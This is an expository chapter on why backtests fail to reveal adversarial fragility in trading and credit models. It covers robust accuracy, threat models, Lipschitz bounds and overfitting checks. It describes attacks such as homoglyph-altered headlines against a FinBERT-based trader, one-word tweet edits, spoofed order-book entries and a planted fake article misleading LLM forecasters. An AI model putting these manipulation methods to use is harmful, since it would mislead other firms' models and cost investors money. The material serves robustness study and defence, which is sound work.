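# Why backtests do not reveal adversarial fragility in financial models

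## What a backtest measures and what a robustness test measures

A backtest runs a model on recorded data to see how it would have performed. Funds backtest models before trading with them, lenders do so before using them to approve loans, and the Basel standards for bank capital require large banks to backtest certain models of market risk. In a robustness test, the tester alters the model's inputs within a stated limit and records which decisions change. A model is adversarially fragile if it decides correctly on a recorded input, but a slight alteration chosen to change that decision makes it decide differently.

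Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, built a trading system that does well in a backtest but is fragile in this sense. The system trades ten large American stocks, using a neural network to forecast each stock's price for the next day and FinBERT, a language model trained on financial text, to score how positive the day's headlines are. Over 14 months outside its training data, from February 2024 to April 2025, it gained 19.22% after trading costs. The researchers then repeated the backtest, changing only one day's headlines about one company. They replaced letters in the company's name with Cyrillic letters that look identical to a human reader.

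They repeated this for each stock and each day with news. The system failed to match 99.1% of the altered headlines to the right company, and on every altered day it made at least one decision that differed from the original run, such as selling instead of buying or skipping a purchase. The final return fell by 3.67 percentage points on average and by 17.7 in the worst case, when Tesla's headlines were altered on 28 February 2024. Altering Nvidia's headlines one day later raised the return by 4.58 points. On average the system still made money, so its owner would probably not have noticed anything wrong.

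The figure of 19.22% does not reveal this weakness. This section explains why a score on recorded data misses it and what kind of test would find it. Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues described the problem early on in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (2021, first circulated in 2020). They wrote that backtesting is a popular way to examine a price model, but that a model may have instabilities that arise in deployment and "cannot be observed on historical data". They thought the danger was greatest with complex neural networks that are hard to interpret. Checking a particular model for such instabilities requires an exact definition of what each test measures, starting with how a forecast becomes a trade.

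### From a forecast to a trade

A forecast moves no money until a rule converts it into an order. In the system of Rizvani and colleagues, the price network reads the last 50 days of prices and trading volume and produces a forecast for tomorrow. The system expresses this as a percentage change from today's price, Δ. It also averages the headline scores, which run from −1 to 1, over the past seven days to get a sentiment figure s. A weighted sum combines the two:

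Σ = w₁Δ + w₂s, with w₁ + w₂ = 1

The system buys if Σ is above a threshold τ and sells short if Σ is below −τ, meaning it sells borrowed shares to profit from a fall in price. Otherwise it holds cash. Orders decided at the end of one day are filled at the next morning's opening price.

A small change in the score can have a large effect near the threshold. Suppose τ is 0.50 and today's score is 0.52. Lowering the score by 0.03 cancels the purchase, but the same change would have no effect on a day with a score of 2.00. The distance between the score and the threshold is called the decision margin. Credit models also have a decision margin, because the lender compares an estimated probability of default with a cut-off. An applicant whose estimate is just below the cut-off has a small margin, however accurate the model is overall.

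In *SAMLAF*, Apruzzese and Rizvani (2026) describe an earlier system from the same research group, a price-only model that traded 38 stocks and gained 25% over a simulated two years. They slightly altered one stock's data on one day. In the example they present, the forecasts hardly changed, but the system made a different trade, which influenced all its later trades. More than 60% of the alterations they tried lowered the system's return over the two years.

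Models that trade within seconds usually use the order book, which is more detailed than daily prices. It lists the outstanding buy and sell orders for an asset by price and size. Suppose buyers are offering $9.00 per share for 400 shares and sellers are asking $9.01 per share for 300. An order to buy 100 shares at $9.01 goes through at once and leaves 200 for sale. An order to buy at $8.98 has no matching seller, so it stays in the book, where every other participant can see it. Placing an order therefore changes the data that other people's models use, even if the order never leads to a trade.

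### Replaying the record and scoring it

A backtest goes through the historical record in date order. At each step the model receives only the data available at that moment, the trading rule turns its forecast into an order, and the simulation fills the order at a recorded price and subtracts costs. A signal computed from a closing price cannot normally be used to buy at that same close, as *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out.

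An out-of-sample test scores the model on a period that was not used to fit it. Walk-forward testing repeats this through the historical record. For example, the developer fits the model on months one to three and scores it on month four, then fits it on months two to four and scores it on month five. The result combines the scores from all the test months. Both methods guard against overfitting, where a model learns chance patterns in its training period, but they score the model only on inputs that appear in the historical record.

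The simplest score is directional accuracy, the share of forecasts that get the direction of the price right. It needs a baseline, which can differ from 50%. *Adaptive Regime-Aware Stock Price Prediction Using Autoencoder-Gated Dual Node Transformers*, a 2026 paper on 20 stocks, compares its model's accuracy of 63% to 78% with the 54% from always predicting a rise.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) corrects for this. It is 1 when every forecast is right, 0 at the level of chance and −1 when every forecast is wrong:

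MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN count the rises and falls that the model called correctly, FP the falls it called rises, and FN the rises it called falls. Over 100 days with 54 rises, a model that always forecasts a rise is right 54% of the time, but its MCC is 0 by convention. A model that correctly calls 31 of the 54 rises and 26 of the 46 falls is right 57% of the time and has an MCC of 0.14.

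Neither figure takes account of money. For that, traders use the cumulative return and the Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return by its variability. *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (2026) gives the usual yearly form for daily returns r after costs, with 252 trading days in a year:

Sharpe ratio = √252 × mean(r) / standard deviation(r)

The formula also shows why a hit rate a few points above chance can be worth a great deal. Suppose trades are independent and each wins or loses the same amount. One trade a day with a hit rate of 52% gives a Sharpe ratio of about 0.64 before costs, and 55% gives 1.6. A hundred such trades a day at 51% give 3.2. Real trades tend to move together, which lowers the ratio, and costs reduce the already narrow advantage. Xu and colleagues cite a reproduction of TradingAgents, a system of cooperating language models, whose Sharpe ratio over one year on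 five stocks was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after.

Goldblum and colleagues note that profitable price models typically beat simple baselines by only a few percentage points. In their setting, where the model chooses between a rise, a fall and no significant change, chance accuracy is 33.33%. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, put the best accuracy then available for day-to-day stock moves at about 60%. Because the margins are so small, an input change that lowers a model's accuracy by a few points can eliminate the advantage that made it worth running.

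### Perturbations, budgets and threat models

A perturbation is a change that a tester or an attacker makes to a model's input, and the perturbation budget limits its size. In forecasting research, the usual budget is a small number ε that caps how far any value may move. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) also requires each day's value to change by the same amount in every input that includes it. This matters for price data because a model with a 50-day window reads the same day's price in 50 successive inputs, and changing that price by a different amount in each would describe a price history that could not exist. Other budgets use measures closer to the business, such as dollars of capital or a share of the order book.

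An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered within the budget so that the model gives a wrong or chosen output. *Adversarial trading* (Miot, 2021) borrows a definition from image recognition research, in which the sample has been "modified very slightly" with the intent to cause a misclassification. Xie and colleagues attacked Stocknet, a stock forecasting model that uses tweets and past prices, with a budget of one tweet and one word. Stocknet had predicted that shares of the mining company BHP would rise. When the researchers added a copy of a genuine tweet about the company with "filled in" changed to "exercised in", the model predicted a fall.

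How worrying such a result is depends on who could make the change. A threat model states who can change which inputs, by how much and with what knowledge of the model. Rizvani and colleagues use a narrow one, in which the attacker is outside the firm and knows only that the system reads headlines and trades a particular stock. The attacker can alter headlines about that stock on one day, in ways a human reader would not notice, but cannot change the prices or the model. Attacks on credit and fraud models are limited differently, because an implausible application or set of accounts would fail other checks. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes, in its list of attacks that researchers have studied, changes to financial reports that remain consistent with accounting rules.

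To find a perturbation's effect, the tester makes a paired run, which is two runs over the same period that differ only in the perturbation. *Contagion on the Trading Floor* reports each measure, including return and Sharpe ratio, as the value from the attacked run minus the value from the clean run. The 3.67-point loss in the headline experiment is one such difference.

### Average case and worst case

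With these terms in place, the two accuracies take a line each. Let x₁ to xₙ be the recorded inputs, y₁ to yₙ the correct answers and f the model, and let 1[…] equal 1 if the statement inside the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Historical accuracy, also called clean accuracy, is an average over recorded inputs:

Historical accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

Robust accuracy at budget ε is the average of the worst result around each input, where δ stands for a perturbation:

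Robust accuracy(ε) = (1/n) Σᵢ min over all δ within ε of 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ]

The minimum is 0 if even one permitted perturbation leads to a wrong answer. The unchanged input is also within the budget, so robust accuracy cannot exceed historical accuracy.

Suppose a model forecasts a rise or a fall on each of ten days and is right on six, so its backtest accuracy is 60%. On four of those six days, its score is so close to the decision threshold that a permitted perturbation could flip the forecast. No permitted perturbation could flip the other two, so its robust accuracy is 20%. A second model could have the same backtest accuracy but a robust accuracy of 60%, if its scores on its six correct days were all too far from the threshold for any permitted perturbation to flip the forecast.

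In practice nobody can try every permitted perturbation, so a tester searches for harmful ones. If the search finds none for an input that has one, the test wrongly counts the model as robust on that input. The measured figure is therefore an upper estimate of robust accuracy, and a better search can only lower it.

A robustness test can easily compute an average where the definition calls for a minimum. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) gives formulas for both. One averages success over all tasks and all the perturbations tried, while the other takes the worst outcome for each task before averaging. Harmful perturbations can do much more damage than typical ones, even with a tiny perturbation budget. When Xie and colleagues changed a word at random, 4.5% of the forecasts Stocknet had got right became wrong. The figure rose to 16.8% when they used optimization to choose the tweet, the word and its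 replacement.

Average scores can also hide changes in predictions because gains and losses cancel. *FinForesight* (2026), a backtesting benchmark for AI research systems, tests systems with slightly altered numbers, such as different units or decimal places, and with reworded questions. Altering the numbers changed between 7% and 9.17% of predictions, and rewording the questions changed between 16.83% and 23.67%, depending on the system. Yet the average score over both kinds of change moved by less than 0.0026. The paper counts that stability in the systems' favour, but it offers little reassurance to someone acting on a single forecast, which may change when the question is reworded.

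Robust accuracy can even fall far below the 50% expected from a coin toss, because the tester knows the right answer for every recorded input and pushes the model away from it. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) describes an experiment that planted one fake news article among the material that language-model forecasters retrieve. The forger did not know how the market would move, and average accuracy barely changed, from 48% without the article to 52% with it. When the article happened to point the right way, accuracy rose from 46% to 86%. When it pointed the wrong way, accuracy fell from 50% to 15%. A robustness test on recorded data resembles the wrong-way cases throughout, because the tester can always push the model toward the wrong answer.

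Nobody could profit by betting against a model with a robust accuracy of 15%, because the perturbations that produce this figure depend on the actual outcomes, which no trader has in advance. The tester could also perturb the inputs to make a model that forecasts the opposite wrong. A high robust accuracy is not very informative by itself either. In a market that rises on 54% of days, a model that forecasts a rise every day has a robust accuracy of 54% under any perturbation budget, because it ignores its inputs.

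## Why recorded data cannot reveal the weakness

Every figure in a backtest, from directional accuracy to the Sharpe ratio, depends only on the model's outputs on the recorded inputs. Robust accuracy also depends on its outputs on nearby inputs, almost none of which ever occurred. This is the main reason a backtest misses adversarial fragility. A second reason is that small changes chosen to do harm add up across a model's inputs, while random changes mostly cancel. A third is that a manipulator chooses inputs based on how the model responds to them, while the recorded inputs arose without regard to the model.

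### Models that agree on every recorded input

Given any model f and a record of n inputs, x₁ to xₙ, we pair each input xᵢ that f gets right with a distinct neighbour zᵢ that lies within the perturbation budget of xᵢ but is not in the record. We then define a second model g that gives a wrong answer at these neighbours and the same output as f everywhere else.

On the first day of a backtest, f and g receive the same input, make the same forecast, place the same order and end up with the same holdings. The same is then true of every later day, so the two backtests match in every trade and every statistic. Yet the robust accuracy of g is zero, because every recorded input that it gets right has a neighbour that it gets wrong. Such a g can be built for any f, including one whose robust accuracy equals its historical accuracy. A backtest result, however good, is therefore compatible with a robust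 accuracy of zero.

The proof requires only that unrecorded neighbours exist, and there are many. Suppose a model reads the last 50 daily prices of a stock. If each price can go up by a cent, go down by a cent or stay the same, one recorded window has 3⁵⁰ variants, or about 7 × 10²³. A backtest over 1,000 days tests the model on 1,000 windows.

One objection is that nobody would build g. Real models do not give wrong answers at isolated points, and their scores usually change gradually as the inputs change. This weakens the conclusion. Let s(x) be the model's score, where the model buys if the score is above zero and sells short if it is below. Suppose that changing every input by at most ε can never change the score by more than L × ε, for some known number L, called a Lipschitz constant. Then input changes of that size cannot flip the model's decision on any day when the score is further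 than L × ε from zero.

With L = 5 and a budget of 0.05, for example, the score can move by at most 0.25. If a model was right on 55% of the recorded days, and on 40% of days it was right with a score more than 0.25 from zero, its robust accuracy is at least 40%. This guarantee depends on knowing L, which has to come from another source because the steepest change in score between any two recorded inputs gives only a minimum for it. For a linear model, L follows directly from the weights, but for a large neural network the exact value is hard to compute and the available bounds are often too loose to be useful. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, also cite proofs that, under certain assumptions, a network with few parameters cannot both fit its training data exactly and have a small L.

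The problem can arise even in a linear model with two inputs. Suppose a trading model receives the same price signal from two data vendors, and their values match on every day in the record. Model A gives the two inputs weights of 0.5 and 0.5, while model B gives them weights of 10.5 and −9.5. When both inputs equal x, model A's score is 0.5x + 0.5x = x and model B's is 10.5x − 9.5x = x, so their backtests are identical.

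On a day when both inputs are 0.8, both models score 0.8 and buy. Now lower the first input by 0.05 and raise the second by 0.05:

Model A: 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.8

Model B: 10.5 × 0.75 − 9.5 × 0.85 = −0.2

Model A still buys, while model B sells short. An attacker or a late update from one vendor could cause this. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the general rule that, for a linear classifier, the distance to the nearest input with a different decision is the size of the score divided by the length of the weight vector. The distance is about 1.13 for model A and 0.057 for model B. In the earlier notation, L is 1 for model A and 20 for model B, so a developer who had required L to be at most 5 would have excluded model B without looking at its returns.

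A record in which the vendors sometimes disagreed would help, but perhaps not much. Model B's score equals the average of the two inputs plus ten times the difference between them. If the vendors never differed by more than 0.001, the two models' scores would never differ by more than 0.01, a gap that would rarely change a trade.

### Small changes that add up

Someone who knows a model's weights exactly can still underestimate its fragility, because intuition about noise is a poor guide to the worst case. Take a linear score with n inputs, s = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and let each input change by at most ε. A perturbation δ shifts the score by w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ. No term can exceed ε|wᵢ|, and a term reaches that value when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as wᵢ. Choosing every sign in this way gives the largest possible shift:

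Largest shift = ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

Reversing all the signs gives an equally large fall. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* to explain why image classifiers fail on changes too small to see. Each input changes very little, but the effects can add up to a large change in the output when there are many inputs.

Now let chance decide the signs, so that each input moves up or down by ε with equal probability. The average shift is zero, and because the variances of independent terms add, the standard deviation is:

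Standard deviation = ε × √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

Suppose a linear model has 100 weights of size 0.1, and every input is moved up or down by 0.05. The largest possible shift in the score is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, but if the directions are random, the standard deviation of the shift is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. A score of 0.3 is then six standard deviations from zero. Random changes would bring it down to zero only if at least 80 of the 100 lowered the score, which happens less than once in a billion trials. Choosing every direction to lower the score takes it to −0.2.

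When the weights are equal in size, the largest shift from n inputs is √n times the standard deviation, or 10 times for 100 inputs and 77 times for 6,000. The order-book models that Goldblum and colleagues attacked take 6,000 values at a time. A trader cannot move these values independently, because an order that stays in the book affects many of them at once, so the real factor is smaller. Random orders still did far less damage than chosen ones in their tests.

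A model can do well in a backtest over several years of noisy market data and still be vulnerable to small adversarial changes, as the calculation shows. Training on extra noise does not solve the problem. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise handwritten digits, and it misread 89.4% of adversarially altered ones. Networks trained on images with two different kinds of random noise added misread 86.2% and 90.4%. Combining models did not help much either. An ensemble of twelve networks misread 91.1% of the digits when the perturbation targeted the whole ensemble, and 87.9% when it targeted only one member.

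### Recorded inputs do not react to the model

The recorded prices for 2024 are the same whichever model a developer tests on them. An attacker's inputs are different for each model, because the attacker selects them for their effect. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, describe the situation as a game in which the developer moves first. The developer commits to a forecaster f, and the attacker then picks the permitted alteration a that does the most damage:

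Choose f to minimise [the maximum over a of error(f, a)]

A backtest measures the error with a set to zero. However long it runs, the second player never moves.

Market history may include manipulation such as spoofing, which the United States banned in 2010. A spoofer places orders to create a false impression of supply or demand, often intending to cancel them. But the spoofers in the record were reacting to the people and programs that traded at the time. A new model was not among them, and it may be sensitive to quite different changes in its inputs. A period of live trading without trouble is also weak evidence that the model is robust, since anyone able to exploit it may not have tried.

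A replayed market also does not respond to new orders. Goldblum and colleagues needed to know what data a model would have received if a tester had placed additional orders, which the record does not contain. They wrote a simulator that adds each test order to every later snapshot of the order book until the record shows a transaction at that price, at which point it treats the order as filled. Their attack uses the simulator to calculate how changing the orders would change the model's forecast. The other traders in the simulation still do exactly what they did in reality, although some of them would probably have reacted to the new orders.

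### Why more history does not help

Collecting more data is the usual response to doubts about a backtest, and for the average it works. If a model is right on 55% of 1,000 days, and the days are independent, the standard error of that figure is:

√(0.55 × 0.45 / 1,000) ≈ 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points

The true average probably lies between about 52% and 58%. With 10,000 days, or roughly 40 years of trading, the standard error falls to 0.5 percentage points. These figures describe the average over days like those in the record, and they put no limit on how badly the model performs on the worst input near each day's recorded input.

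The earlier proof holds for any n, so a developer with 10,000 days of data faces the same difficulty as one with 1,000. Models A and B have identical backtests as long as the two vendors agree. One day on which the vendors clearly disagreed would distinguish them. Instead of waiting for such a day, the tester can take a recorded day, change the two inputs and run both models again. Recorded data are therefore still useful as starting points for a robustness test.

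More data can help in training, though not in revealing the weakness. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) cites a proof that, in a simple statistical setting, learning a robust classifier takes many more examples than learning an accurate one, and that the number needed grows with the number of inputs. Enough data for a good backtest may therefore be too little to train a robust model by the same method.

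### Why training produces fragile models

The argument so far shows only that a fragile model can have an excellent backtest. Experiments show that ordinary training produces such models. In the study by Salvatore and colleagues, one standard image network classified 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly. When an attack could change each pixel by up to 3% of its range, the network's accuracy fell to 0%. According to the study, researchers still do not agree on why adversarial examples exist, more than a decade after their discovery. There are three main theories, and most of the evidence for them comes from images.

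The oldest explanation is local linearity. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave almost linearly near any given input, partly because designers choose components that make training easy. Many small changes to the input can therefore add up to a large change in the output, as they do in a linear model. They supported this by attacking networks in a single step, using a linear approximation to decide whether to raise or lower each pixel by a fixed amount. This method is exact for a linear model. A linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6% was wrong on 99% of the altered digits.

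The theory also explains why a perturbation computed on one model often works on another, which is called transfer. If different networks resemble the same linear classifier, they should share its mistakes. When a neural network and a linear classifier both misread an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for a type of network that responds much less linearly.

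Later measurements are evidence against the theory. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks were less linear in the direction of an attack than in a random direction, the opposite of what the theory assumes. Salvatore and colleagues point out that attacks that take many small steps work better than single-step attacks, which would be odd if the score were linear. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes experiments in which linear classifiers had no adversarial examples. A linear model with few inputs and small weights may be perfectly robust, as model A shows.

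The idea may nevertheless suit forecasting models better than image networks. Anand and Pappas studied a forecaster built largely from linear operations. For a simplified, fully linear version, they proved that the worst error from a perturbation of size 1 equals the largest singular value of the matrix that turns past values into forecasts, which is the most the matrix can stretch any input. They also devised a perturbation without using the forecaster, assuming only that its output grows roughly in proportion to its input. On a series of daily births in the United States, this perturbation raised the average error from 379 to 922. Some of these perturbations may have been large, because a detector limited them rather than a fixed size, and none of the series tested were prices.

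A second theory attributes fragility to the data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that data contain patterns that are highly predictive but easy to change, and that a model trained for accuracy will use them. In their main experiment, they altered each training image slightly so that an existing network mistook it for another class, then labelled it as that class. The new labels looked wrong to a person, but a network trained only on these images still did well on ordinary ones, as *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) recounts. The slight alterations must therefore have contained real information about the classes.

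If this applies to markets, a developer who chooses the model with the best backtest will tend to choose a more fragile one. Suppose an excess of buy orders slightly below the best price tends to come before a rise. A model that uses this pattern will do better in a backtest than one that ignores it, but anyone with some capital can create such an excess and so change the model's prediction. A later section examines the disputed question of whether making a model robust must reduce its accuracy.

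Papers published this year both support and qualify the theory. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends it to medical data. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which robust networks do better than standard ones, and argues that fragile features can mislead a model even without an attacker. It also cites earlier work which found that these features help only when a network learns from labelled examples. Price and credit models usually learn that way, from recorded price moves and defaults, so this limit rarely exempts them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* adds that some adversarial examples do not use such features and seem to exploit flaws specific to one set of weights. Retraining might remove such a flaw, but a new model would probably learn a predictive feature again.

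The remaining theory concerns directions in which the training data never vary, and models A and B are its simplest case. Standard training adjusts each weight in proportion to its input, so if two inputs are always equal, their weights receive the same adjustments and the difference between the weights never changes. A model whose weights happened to start 20 apart would end 20 apart, like model B.

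Melamed and colleagues proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer. They assumed that all the data lie in a flat subspace of the possible inputs, as happens when some input features are exact linear combinations of others. Training then leaves the part of the weights that points out of the subspace at its random initial values. If enough directions are unused compared with the number of neurons, a small perturbation along those directions flips the network's decision with high probability. The same direction works for every input in the subspace, and only the size needed varies. Fixed perturbations that work on many inputs, called universal perturbations, are especially relevant to trading because an attacker can compute them in advance without knowing what the market will do.

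The proof also suggests L2 regularisation as a remedy. It shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step, and in unused directions the data produce no gradient to offset the shrinkage. If each step removes 0.1%, a difference of 20 between two weights falls to about 0.13 after 5,000 steps. Model B would have ended up close to model A, with almost no effect on its backtest. Starting from smaller weights has a similar benefit, but in the experiments of Melamed and colleagues it made almost no difference to perturbations that stayed within the subspace.

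How much fragility this theory explains is therefore an empirical question. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) measured the directions of perturbations that fool image networks and found that nearly all of their effect came from the part pointing away from natural images. However, Salvatore and colleagues cite a 2019 study that found adversarial examples among realistic images too. Real data also rarely lie exactly in a subspace. In a widely used set of small photographs, each image has 3,072 values, but 98 directions account for 90% of the variation. The images vary a little in the other directions, so training constrains the model weakly there. The same is probably true of related stocks, whose prices tend to move together.

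### Work since 2025

Several recent studies try to find a common cause behind these theories. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, note that a network can represent more features than it has neurons by letting features share directions. Only a few features are active in a typical input, so they seldom interfere much. An attacker can slightly activate many of them at once, and the interference adds up, just as the small changes do in a linear score.

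In toy networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units, those whose features shared directions more were generally more vulnerable to attack. Adversarial training, in which the network also trains on altered inputs, made them more robust and reduced the sharing. In ResNet18, a real image network, robustness also appeared to reduce sharing, based on an indirect measure. The researchers could not test whether sharing affects robustness there because they had no way to change the sharing. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects these results to the theory of fragile features. It proposes that adversarial training drops such features because they cause large losses under attack and interfere more with others.

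Salvatore and colleagues explain the fragility geometrically. They studied the region containing all inputs that a network confidently assigns to one class, such as "cat". For images with 3,072 values, this region extended in about 3,060 dimensions in a standard network, while real images of a class varied in about 20 at most. A region that large passes close to almost every image, so a small change is enough to move an image into it. Across 18 networks, those with smaller regions had higher robust accuracy. This is a correlation, and the argument that the region's size causes the fragility relies on a simplified model of its shape.

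The number of inputs alone seems to affect how easily a model can be fooled. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, trained 192 networks on the same pictures at four resolutions, from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels. Adversarial examples were easier to construct at higher resolutions. For one network, the average squared change per pixel needed to fool it on 90% of images fell by a factor of ten. If this carries over to finance, there is more reason to suspect fragility in a model that takes thousands of order-book values than in one that takes ten ratios from a loan application.

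The same study suggests that a robust classifier may be possible. Under some theorems, adversarial examples are unavoidable for any classifier with enough inputs, but these apply only if each class spreads fairly evenly over the space of possible inputs. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated how much of that space real image classes occupy and found that the share shrinks very fast as the resolution rises, so the theorems no longer guarantee adversarial examples. The researchers leave open whether the fragility they measured comes from the geometry, the data or the design of the networks.

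### Ordinary shifts in market conditions

People who run financial models already worry that markets change. Interest rates rise, a crisis begins, or a pattern stops working because too many funds trade on it. Goldblum and colleagues mention such shifts separately from the instabilities they look for with their attacks, and models A and B show why.

Suppose a crash takes both vendors' signals from 0.8 to −0.6. This change is 28 times as large as the perturbation of 0.05, but the vendors still agree, so both models score −0.6 and sell. Even a backtest that includes several crashes would not distinguish the two models. The inputs 0.75 and 0.85 are much closer to the recorded 0.8 and 0.8, but they are off-distribution because the process behind the record never produced two different values. Distance from past data is therefore a poor measure of the danger, which depends on whether the inputs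 move in a direction that the record covers.

A recession changes the right answer for a credit model because more borrowers with a given income and debt will default. A model that keeps its old estimates becomes wrong even though each application looks familiar, but more recent data can correct it. Changing a letter in a headline to an identical-looking one does not affect the company's prospects, so the correct decision stays the same. More recent data will not help a model misled by the altered headline unless they happen to contain similar alterations.

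The two problems can overlap. Two stocks that moved together for ten years may stop doing so after a merger falls through, and a model with large opposing weights on them will then make the same mistake as model B, even with no attacker. A longer record could have exposed that weakness if it included an earlier separation, but a perturbation test can expose it without such a record by moving the two prices apart.

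## What standard validation checks and what it leaves untested

Few firms approve a model on a single backtest. Validators usually check that no information from the test period reached the model in training, and that the developer did not simply pick the luckiest of many versions. They may also simulate a crash or add noise to the model's inputs. Each of these checks corrects a real error, but the first two use only recorded inputs and so, like the backtest, miss adversarial fragility. The other two change the inputs, but validators rarely use them to search for the small change that does the most harm.

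### Leakage

A backtest is too optimistic if information from the test period reaches the model during training, an error known as leakage. Suppose a model forecasts a share's return over the next five days. The training label for the last day before the test period depends on prices from the first five days of that period, so the model trains on some of the data used to test it.

The standard remedies come from Marcos López de Prado's textbook *Advances in Financial Machine Learning* (2018). Purging deletes every training example whose label overlaps with the test period, here the last five. An embargo removes more examples next to the test period, because inputs close together in time are very similar. If a model's input is 15 days of prices, two inputs one day apart share 14 of those days, so splitting the data at random would test the model on near-copies of its training examples.

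Both remedies delete examples and leave the remaining inputs unchanged. The model may differ slightly because it trains on less data, but the test still covers only recorded market inputs.

### Selection among many trials

Developers usually try many versions of a model, with different inputs, thresholds and network sizes. The best result among 200 versions will look good even if none has any predictive skill. Two measures estimate how much of a result comes from picking the best version.

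Bailey, Borwein, López de Prado and Zhu set out the first in *The probability of backtest overfitting* (2017). It estimates how often the version that wins on one half of the data does worse than the typical version on the other half:

1. Put the daily returns of all N versions in a table, with a row for each day and a column for each version.
2. Cut the table into S consecutive blocks of equal length, where S is an even number.
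3. Choose half of the blocks and find the version with the highest Sharpe ratio on them.
4. Find that version's rank r on the other half, where 1 is the worst and N the best, and compute ω = r / (N + 1) and λ = ln(ω / (1 − ω)).
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every possible choice of blocks.

Probability of backtest overfitting = share of choices for which λ ≤ 0

λ is zero when the winner lands exactly in the middle of the ranking and negative when it lands lower. Sixteen blocks give 12,870 choices. If the winner among 200 versions ranks 50th from the bottom on the other half, ω is 0.249 and λ is −1.1, so that choice counts as a failure. When no version has any skill, winning on one half is no guide to the other, and the probability averages 50%.

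The second measure is the deflated Sharpe ratio, from a 2014 paper of that name by Bailey and López de Prado. It starts with the Sharpe ratio that the best of N worthless versions would be expected to show by luck:

SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))]

V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the versions, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, γ is about 0.577 and e about 2.718. The measure then compares the observed ratio SR with this benchmark:

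Deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skew × SR + (kurt − 1)/4 × SR²)]

T is the number of returns, and skew and kurt are their skewness and kurtosis, which are 0 and 3 for a normal distribution. For daily returns, both Sharpe ratios are daily, without the √252 factor that annualizes them. The result is the confidence, between 0 and 1, that the strategy beats the best that luck would have produced.

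Suppose a developer tests 100 versions over 1,000 days, and their daily Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of 0.0316, which is what chance alone would give. SR₀ is then 0.080 a day, or 1.27 a year. If the best version has a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.5 and normally distributed returns, its deflated Sharpe ratio is 0.68. If the developer had tried only one version and got the same result, SR₀ would have been zero and the deflated Sharpe ratio would have been 0.999.

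Both measures use only returns, so they cannot distinguish a robust model from a fragile one that gives the same output on every recorded input.

These checks may catch some fragile models indirectly, since a model that has learned chance patterns probably also reacts to irrelevant details. But unlike chance patterns, which stop working on new data, the patterns that Ilyas and colleagues blamed for adversarial examples continue to predict well until someone tampers with them. A model that relies on such patterns can pass every test for overfitting because its historical accuracy is genuine.

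### Language models that remember the past

Purging cannot remove all the information about the test period from a language model, because its developer may have trained it on news and commentary written years later. In a backtest set in February 2020, such a model might sell airline shares because its training data described the pandemic that followed. Its return would then reflect memorized events instead of forecasting skill.

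The strictest control is to test the model only on dates after its training data end, but this leaves few days to test on. For a model whose training data ended in June 2026, only about 105 trading days were available by early December, and an accuracy of 55% over that period has a standard error of 4.9 percentage points. A developer who needs a longer test can use earlier periods and mask names and dates so that the model cannot easily recognise the episode. A sharp fall in returns after masking suggests that memory contributed to the original result, although masking may also remove information that the model was using legitimately.

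If the model retrieves news, the developer also has to block articles published after the date of each forecast. This filter checks only the publication date, so it lets through a forged article with an acceptable date or a genuine headline with a few altered letters.

Unlike the other date controls, masking changes the model's input. However, it applies the same replacement throughout, and nobody chooses the replacement for its effect on the decision. Trying many neutral names for the same company and recording the worst result would be closer to a robustness test.

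### Stress tests, synthetic prices and noise

Data from a calm period don't show how a model or portfolio would perform in a crisis. Stress tests address this by making large changes to the inputs. A historical stress test applies the market moves of a past crisis, such as autumn 2008, to today's positions. A hypothetical one uses invented moves, such as a 30% fall in share prices together with a rise of three percentage points in interest rates.

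A stress test estimates the effect of large market moves, while an adversarial test checks whether a small input change alters a model's decision when it shouldn't. For a fund with $100 million in shares, a stress test might show that a 30% fall would cost $30 million if the model did not sell in time. An adversarial test of the same fund might change one closing price from $50.00 to $50.02 and check whether the model still buys.

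Passing a crash stress test is no evidence that a model would pass a perturbation test, or vice versa. A model that buys every day regardless of its inputs would lose the full $30 million in the crash, but no perturbation could change its decision. Another model might sell promptly in every simulated crash and still reverse an ordinary trade when a price changes by two cents.

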